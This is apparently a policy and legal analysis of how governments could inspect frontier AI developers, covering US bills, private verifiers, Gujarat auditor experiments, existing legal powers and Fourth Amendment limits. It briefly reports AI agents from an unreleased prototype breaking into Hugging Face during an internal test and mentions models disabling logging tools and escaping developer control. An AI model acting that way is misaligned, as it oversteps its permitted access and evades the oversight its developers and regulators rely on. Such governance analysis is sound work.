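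That text covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years counts as a large developer, and must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period counts as a very large developer, and must also retain a licensed verifier.

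The verifier has a harder job than the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while the verifier judges whether the promises and the safeguards behind them are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they provide enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or escape from the developer's control.

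The process would run as follows:

1. The company gives the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time.
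3. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the under secretary its response, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

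All of this explicitly covers internal use. Simultaneous delivery also closes a loophole in the Illinois law, which may let a developer redact the audit report before the state sees it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary can demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, and can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a finding or follow up on an incident.

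Officials would still rely mostly on the verifier for information about the company. Under the bill's verification rules, the under secretary gets reports and documents but has no right to enter a laboratory or query a model. An under secretary who doubted a report could order another assessment but could not send staff to inspect the company.

The government keeps the power to stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Because the power covers internal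 use, it could have applied to the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in if someone had recognized the danger in time.

The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have up to a year to retain a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. Even if that happened on the day the rules appeared, a company could wait about 18 months after enactment before retaining one. If no qualified organization applied for a license, the duty to retain a verifier would never begin. Private verification might therefore arrive no sooner than the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act.

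### The MONITOR Act and the White House accord

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere. Under the bill, licensed verifiers would evaluate models and the government would decide whether to approve them. Requiring approval before release would not, on its own, cover models that a company never releases.

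The only arrangement with a 2026 deadline is voluntary. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The president's AI task force later gave each company until December 31 to hire its own outside safety auditor. The accord is not a law, so no one could enforce it against a company that gave its auditor too little access. Companies may also be able to count arrangements they already have, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling the accord.

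Thirteen days before the signing, ARI published a coalition letter objecting that such promises cover only what companies allow. The signatories asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits, examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and government-written safety standards. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these requests.

The table sets out the four arrangements with the clearest terms.

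| | Who inspects | What they may see | Who pays | Who can stop a model | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy program | Code, training data and weights, on request | Government | Nobody on test results alone; companies that refuse to take part may not release models | Program within 90 days of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Licensed verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems, including for internal use | Developer | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Up to a year after the first suitable license |
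| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before internal and external deployment | Government | Commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Whatever the company agrees to show | Developer | Only the company | December 31, 2026 |

### The argument for private verifiers

The theory behind licensed verifiers comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their design, a government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licenses of those that fail. In *A Framework for the Private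 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in which companies that join gain protection from some lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act follows Hadfield and Clark closely. A verifier applying for a license submits a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary must find the plan adequate. The under secretary must revoke the license if a developer the verifier has assessed turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier also loses its license if it is no longer independent or its methods become obsolete.

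Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that private organizations already have the expertise, can change their methods faster than an agency can change its rules, and will improve those methods under competition.

Of the arguments for private verifiers, expertise has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in, and a METR researcher found weaknesses at Anthropic that the company had missed. The Commerce Department's testing center has lost staff and two directors in a year. But Congress decides what the center can pay, and an AI regulator that charged companies for supervision, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks, could compete for some of the same people. Today's gap is a good reason to use private evaluators now, but a weaker reason to write a law that assumes the gap is permanent.

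Private verifiers can change their tests faster than an agency that puts its tests into formal rules. The agency has to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing a test, while a verifier could add one as soon as it learned of a new form of deception. The government could get much of the same benefit by letting its own evaluators choose their tests case by case, as bank examiners do.

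Competition among verifiers helps only if somebody can tell good verification from bad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because some of its requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to every bill discussed here, since government evaluators lack those methods too. Several verifiers trying different approaches might develop them faster than one agency would. But a company choosing its verifier has little reason to pick the one whose approach finds the most problems.

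### Developers would choose their own referees

Critics of licensed verifiers mainly fear that a company will pick a lenient one. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make verifiers disclose their funding sources. It also orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. For the annual compliance audit, it bars financial ties between company and auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result. The draft bill that Anthropic has circulated has a similar payment rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

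A ban on results-based fees leaves in place a larger incentive to write favorable reports, because the company still decides whether to hire the verifier again next year. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients of equal value. If it writes an honest, damaging report, the client leaves with probability *r*. If it writes a false, favorable one, the government catches it with probability *q* and revokes its license, and it loses all *n* clients. Honest reporting loses the verifier fewer clients on average only if *nq* > *r*, or *q* > *r*/*n*.

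Suppose a client offended by an honest report leaves 40% of the time, and a verifier caught filing a false report loses its license. A verifier with ten clients then has a financial reason to be honest if the government catches more than 4% of false reports, but a verifier with one client has that reason only if the government catches more than 40%. Few companies are large enough to need a licensed verifier, so most verifiers would have only one or two such clients, and the threat of losing a license would deter them least. Professional pride and concern for reputation would also encourage honesty, but a law should not depend on them.

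More competition can make the problem worse. Suppose each licensed verifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a badly run company, and the company can learn in advance which ones would approve it. If the company can choose its verifier, its chance of approval rises from 10% with one verifier to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%, with five. If an official assigned the verifier at random, the chance would stay at 10% however many there were.

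The FRONTIER Act also limits lawsuits against verifiers. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue only over willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organizations could take the work, because one disaster could cost far more than they could pay. But the protection also covers carelessness, which leaves license revocation as the main penalty for a verifier that does a poor job.

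### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors whom companies choose comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied 473 plants and chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four changes:

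- plants received an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many were invented. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

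The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment and central payment would have achieved without the repeated measurements. It is still strong evidence that private auditors can become much more honest when their income stops depending on the companies they audit and someone checks their work.

The FRONTIER Act contains half of that package. The under secretary can order an assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much as the engineers repeated measurements in Gujarat, and a verifier that fails can lose its license. But the company still chooses and pays its verifier. Congress could change that by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A levy of $5 million a year per company would be about 0.15% of the AI spending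 of a company at the $10 billion threshold.

The repeat checks in the Gujarat design would be harder to copy. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and show that an auditor's reading was wrong. But two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so different answers would not prove that either was dishonest. Repeat checks would work better on narrower facts, such as what share of agent activity a company's monitors cover, how often a model disabled its logging tool in a standard test, or whether the command logs have gaps. Licensing rules could require verifiers to report such facts separately from their overall judgment.

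Random assignment also makes it harder for verifiers to get to know a company's systems, which may take months. Assigning each verifier for two or three years would preserve some of that knowledge without letting the company choose its verifier. Some verifiers would still have to refuse a company because their staff used to work there.

### Why government staff would still matter

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. When the regulator's staff could choose, they sent inspectors to plants they suspected and found more of the extreme violators. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the staff cut pollution about three times as much as the same number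 of random visits.

The two results are compatible. A company should have no say in who inspects it, and inspectors do better when they can follow their own suspicions. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have that freedom, because they can request any record they reasonably need. The officials overseeing them would have much less freedom, because they would learn where to look mainly from the verifiers' reports.

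A small government staff with its own right of entry would fix this at moderate cost. Verifiers could do the routine monitoring, which takes the most labor, while officials repeated a sample of their checks and visited any company whose reports showed suspiciously few problems. The SAFE AI Act would provide the officials and the FRONTIER Act the verifiers, but none of the three bills combines the two with random assignment and central payment. But a government evaluator who hopes for a job at the company would also have a motive for leniency, which no payment rule removes.

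## Legal powers governments already have to demand access

Until Congress passes one of the bills before it, officials must rely on voluntary arrangements and on existing laws, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes. Together these give officials four kinds of power:

- consent, where a company lets officials in and can change its mind
- contract, where a company has promised access in exchange for something, such as a sale, and owes only what it promised
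- compelled information, where officials can demand documents, reports or testimony and penalize a refusal
- compelled entry, where officials can examine a company's premises or systems for themselves, whether or not it agrees

The power to demand information is weaker than the power to enter, even when the company obeys. A subpoena gets officials the records they thought to request, after the company's own staff have searched for them. With a right of entry, they could open the company's ticket queue and find a switched-off logging tool they hadn't known existed.

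Most access today depends on the developer's consent, including access under the federal testing agreements, under the 30-day review in the June executive order, and through the evaluators' work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Contracts with government customers

An agency that buys AI services can make access a term of the contract. Standard federal terms for commercial purchases let the agency inspect or test what the seller delivers. This covers the delivered model, but not the research models the seller's staff use. An agency could ask for more, such as visits to the seller's offices or reports of incidents involving internal models. But the developer could turn down the sale, and any access it agreed to would normally end with the contract.

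Agencies can also penalize a supplier by designating it a supply chain risk, as the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) did to Anthropic in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The designation can lose a company business, but it does not give officials access to the company's systems.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

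The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, for example by making companies fill federal orders first. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, entitles the president to obtain information, require reports, take sworn testimony and "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. Read literally, this authorizes compelled entry. The text does not limit the premises to factories or the property to products on sale, so it could cover a server that holds an unreleased model.

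An inspection must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. If the government had placed a priority order with a developer, officials could plausibly inspect the company to check that it was filling the order. An inspection to learn whether a model deceives its makers has a weaker connection to the Act.

In 2003 Congress added that the president's authority includes obtaining information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A study of frontier AI would easily fit this provision, but it mentions only obtaining information, not inspecting premises. The government could argue that inspection is one way of obtaining information.

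The president must also issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose and it is clear that no federal agency already has adequate data. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let its officials apply for an inspection warrant if a company refuses them access to its premises.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the main deterrents are prison for individual executives and a court order, which the president can seek under the next section of the Act.

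The Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On September 2, President Trump signed another act extending many expiring programs, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the extensions, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Defense Production Act's expiry to December 11, 2026.

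Unlike some provisions of the Act, section 705 can expire. Its wording gives the president these powers for two years after the Act lapses, but it is unclear how that would work if section 705 lapsed too. A House bill would extend the Act until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

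The government has already used the Act to compel information from AI developers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on the training of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The requirement covered planned and ongoing training, so it applied well before models were released. The Commerce Department began collecting answers in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order did not provide for officials to visit laboratories.

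The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, a provision of military law, has almost the same inspection wording as the Defense Production Act. It applies only to enforcing certain chapters of military law, so it is an even less natural basis than the Act for examining an AI model.

### Federal Trade Commission subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel information from most companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

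These demands can cover records about internal systems if they are relevant to a possible violation. For example, if a company assured its customers that it could contain its models, files on a break-in by an unreleased prototype would be relevant to whether the company had misled them.

The FTC can also require companies to file special reports without suspecting a violation. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger technology companies to report on their AI investments and partnerships. A similar order about internal deployment would let officials compare practices across companies. But FTC staff would read the companies' answers rather than query their models. If a company refused to comply, the commission would have to go to court.

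### The June 2026 export control order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license to export something. Just Security explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment about buyers in China that may be linked to weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a license for any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

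For foreign nationals inside the United States, the order relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal dispute is over whether a model that answers a prompt has been "released" to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release stretches the word considerably, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

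Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Six days after the letter, members of Congress wrote to Commerce asking it to identify every legal authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

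The government's theory is strongest when applied to the developer's own staff. An employee who works directly with the weights receives the technology, which according to the essay is probably a release under export law. The law could therefore bar a company's foreign researchers from working with a model it has not made public, which gives the government some control over internal deployment.

Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, stating in its letter that a license was "no longer required", including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech had sued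 over the order on June 23, but the withdrawal a week later left the legal theory unsettled.

An export order lets the government restrict a model without giving officials a right to examine it. Its main value for access is as a threat. In July a House member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. Some of the consent that American officials now receive may therefore be less than voluntary. (Whether politics influenced the choice of Anthropic is a separate question.)

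Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, accepts that the order may have been justified but calls its legal basis ad hoc and potentially questionable, with no due process for the company. A license requirement could also lead to inspection, because the export control statute lets officials demand records and inspect controlled items. Commerce ended that possibility for Fable and Mythos when it withdrew the letter.

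### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws require developers to report information about their internal systems, mainly through regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. None of the laws gives officials a right to enter a laboratory or query a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

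According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their state filings on ownership and business up to date.

The quality of the information depends heavily on the company. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework that describes its practices in general terms. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules that demand more, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as a federal agency could. Illinois's law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to define what a good audit involves.

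*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the design behind SB 53, in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For now, California's attorney general can use general investigative subpoenas to get the records behind a suspicious summary, but SB 53 adds no power to test the model that the summary describes.

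Employees can fill some of that gap. California and Illinois protect staff who report certain dangers, and require developers to tell staff their rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer could therefore alert officials to something the quarterly summary omitted. Officials would not have to know what to ask for, but they would depend on an employee deciding to speak.

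### The European Union's power to query models

The EU's AI Act gives officials the clearest existing power to query a model without its developer's consent. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep under the Act, along with any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to request this information.

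Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk (one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole). It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then request access through an interface for sending queries or through other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. This amounts to compelled remote access to the model, without entry into the company's offices.

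Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum is $150 million, which is 15,000 times the maximum fine for an offense under section 705.

The code of practice supplements these powers by agreement, though it gives officials no right to enter a laboratory. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, and to report serious incidents, so officials receive much of what they would otherwise have to request. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

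Whether Articles 91 and 92 apply to unreleased models is disputed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

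Supporters of coverage can cite the same recital, because a model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to providing that product. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

There is a fairly good case that the EU AI Act covers a model that a company is preparing to launch in Europe, because the company must notify the European Commission soon after learning that the model will cross the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The case is weakest for a research prototype that staff use only in California and that the company never plans to sell, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

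Article 75 also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system when one company makes both the system and the model it is built on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under EU product law, these powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. But they apply to systems on the EU market or in use there, and European officials cannot exercise them in San Francisco. Officials could enter a developer's European office, but they might find no one there with access to the model's weights.

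### What Britain can compel

AISI is part of a government department, and no statute gives it powers over developers, so it cannot compel them to do anything. When Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, AISI could not legally require it to. AISI can publish its findings, build expertise that companies want and remind them of earlier promises.

Other British regulators have stronger powers for narrower purposes. The data protection regulator can issue an assessment notice that requires an organization to let officials onto its premises, show them equipment and documents, and make staff available for interview. Because the notice must concern personal data, it could help officials find out whether a developer had trained a model on people's private messages, but it would not let them test whether the model can hack into a bank.

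### Entering an office and querying an unreleased model tomorrow

No regulatory power currently gives an American official clear authority to enter a developer's San Francisco office and type questions into a model that the company has not released.

| Source of power | Enter the office? | Query the unreleased model? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements and invitations | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | The company can refuse |
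| Federal purchasing contracts | If the contract allows it | Usually only models the agency buys | The company can decline the sale |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Possibly | Unclear | Limited purpose; expires December 11 unless renewed |
| FTC subpoenas | No | No | They reach records and testimony |
| Export controls | Possibly, to inspect a controlled item | Unclear | The model must first be subject to controls |
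| State laws | No | No | They require reports and, in Illinois, private audits |
| EU AI Act | Not in the United States | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Dispute over unreleased models |

Section 705 comes closest. Even if a court accepted that the purpose fitted the Act, it would have to decide whether "inspection" of property includes using it. Reading a server's logs is clearly inspection, but giving the model new tasks may not be, because it uses the company's computers to produce new evidence. The Act's wording does not settle this, and the company could also challenge the inspection on constitutional grounds.

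Federal agents can already search a frontier AI developer's office under a criminal warrant if they persuade a judge that evidence of a crime is probably there. They could seize records of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but the warrant would not let them return each week to check how the company was using its newest model.

The official's quickest route is therefore to ask the company. The company's lawyers would know that it could probably refuse lawfully, but they would also remember what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

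## Constitutional limits on compelled inspection

Congress could close the gaps in section 705 with a law that lets officials enter a developer's offices and query its unreleased models, but it would have to grant that power clearly. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that AI licensing needs new legislation because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance. The same doctrine weakens any attempt to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the basis for regular laboratory inspections.

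A clear law would still face constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the First protects speech. None forbids inspecting AI companies, but each constrains how Congress could write the law.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on a protected area to get information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. Walking into a laboratory to read its incident tickets is therefore a search, and reading them over a network connection without permission probably is too. A seizure is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property, so running an inspector's tests on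 a developer's computers might count as one if it displaced the company's own work.

Mark and Scher cover the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, but not the Fourth Amendment. The best guide to how courts would treat AI inspectors is a line of Fourth Amendment cases about inspections of apartments, gun dealers, mines and junkyards.

### Warrants without suspicion

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who faced prosecution for turning away housing inspectors. It held that inspectors generally need a warrant if the occupant refuses them, even when they are looking for bad wiring rather than evidence of a crime. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court applied this rule to a locked warehouse whose owner had refused a fire inspection.

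*Camara* also made these warrants much easier to get. For an ordinary search warrant, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A housing inspector checking every building on a street has no such evidence. The Court held that reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their age or the time since the last visit, are enough. A court order issued on this basis is called an administrative warrant. LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*, a textbook, compares it to the hated general warrants of the colonial period, though a judge must issue it.

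*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) extended the warrant requirement to workplace safety inspections. Federal law let safety inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant, and an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned one away. The government argued that companies would hide hazards while the inspector went for a warrant. The Court replied that an inspector could get one without telling the company and come back unannounced. To get a warrant, the agency needs either specific evidence of a violation or proof that it chose the company under a general plan with neutral criteria.

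An AI agency could easily write such a plan. The plan might require visits to every developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, on about four randomly chosen dates a year. A judge could then approve each visit even with no sign of wrongdoing. But each warrant would cover only one visit, and four visits a year would have only about a 6% chance of coinciding with a given six-day test run.

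The agency also could not use administrative inspection warrants to conduct a criminal investigation. If officials suspected an AI company of a crime, they would need a criminal warrant to search for evidence of it. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid, which the government had sought on a weaker showing than a criminal warrant requires (Inside Privacy, *U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*).

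### The exception for closely regulated industries

Inspectors can sometimes enter businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. This exception began with alcohol in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), where the Supreme Court accepted that liquor dealers had long been subject to close inspection. The Court still disapproved the forced search because Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry but had not authorized agents to enter by force.

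*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun dealers, although federal gun regulation was much newer. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will examine the business. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court extended the exception to mines, which federal law required inspectors to visit on a regular schedule. If a mine operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction.

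In *New York v. Burger*, police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the vehicles anyway, under a state law that allowed warrantless inspections, and found stolen ones. The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the law and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business:

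- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business
- warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulatory scheme
- the law provides an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections for a specific purpose and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because operators had no chance to challenge a demand before facing punishment. Except in cases such as consent or an emergency, the target of an administrative search must have an opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker can consider an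 objection before the target has to comply.

The Court did not think this would slow officials down much. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, often a simple form, without evidence of a violation. Most businesses comply. If one objects, a judge decides, and an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the records in the meantime.

Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court answered that in 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even if hotels had qualified, the city's rule would have failed two of the *Burger* conditions.

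### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

*Patel* left hotels off the list of closely regulated industries mainly because they are not dangerous in themselves and because most of the rules that applied to them, such as business licensing and taxes, also applied to many other businesses.

The government has a good argument that frontier AI development is hazardous in itself, as mining is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside the company that built them, not on a criminal's instructions. This weakens the comparison a developer could make to a hotel, an ordinary business that criminals sometimes misuse.

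The government's case is weaker on regulation. No federal law requires a license to train a model, and the state laws mainly require reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that match industry practice had become law. A company subject to little more than reporting duties has no obvious reason to expect inspections.

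Frontier AI's short history would count against the government but would not settle whether it could inspect without a warrant. *Burger* quotes *Dewey*'s warning that a rule based only on the age of regulation would be absurd, because it would never allow warrantless inspections in new industries such as nuclear power. However, New York had regulated junk shops for at least 140 years, and the Court in *Burger* treated car dismantling as a modern branch of that trade, whereas frontier AI has no comparable regulated predecessor.

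Congress probably could not make frontier AI a closely regulated industry just by passing an inspection law. In *Patel* the Court remarked that Los Angeles had "wisely" refrained from arguing that its own inspection rule made hotels closely regulated. Congress would have a better case if it enacted licensing requirements, safety standards and record-keeping duties and made inspection one part of that system.

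Lower courts have applied the exception for closely regulated businesses inconsistently. In a case about a Kansas kennel whose owner had to make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. Relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of regulation and whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* argues that a federal trial court in New York read the exception too broadly.

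In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads *Patel* as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries. But the Court decided *Patel* 5–4, and three of the five justices in the majority have since left, so a future decision could widen the exception again. Today a court would probably hold that frontier AI is not closely regulated, though several years of federal licensing could change that.

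### A permanent inspector under the three *Burger* conditions

An invented law, the Frontier Inspection Act, shows how the conditions would work. It has four provisions:

1. The Act covers every company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
2. The Commerce Department stations at least one permanent inspector at each company.
3. The inspector may enter any room, read any record and query any model, at any hour and without a warrant.
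4. An executive who refuses the inspector commits a crime and may go to prison for up to a year.

If a court accepted that frontier AI is closely regulated, the *Burger* conditions would apply, and the government would easily prove a substantial interest. In *Burger*, it was enough that thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in New York in 1976, causing losses of over $225 million. Congress could cite the break-ins of 2026 and the risk of a far more expensive attack.

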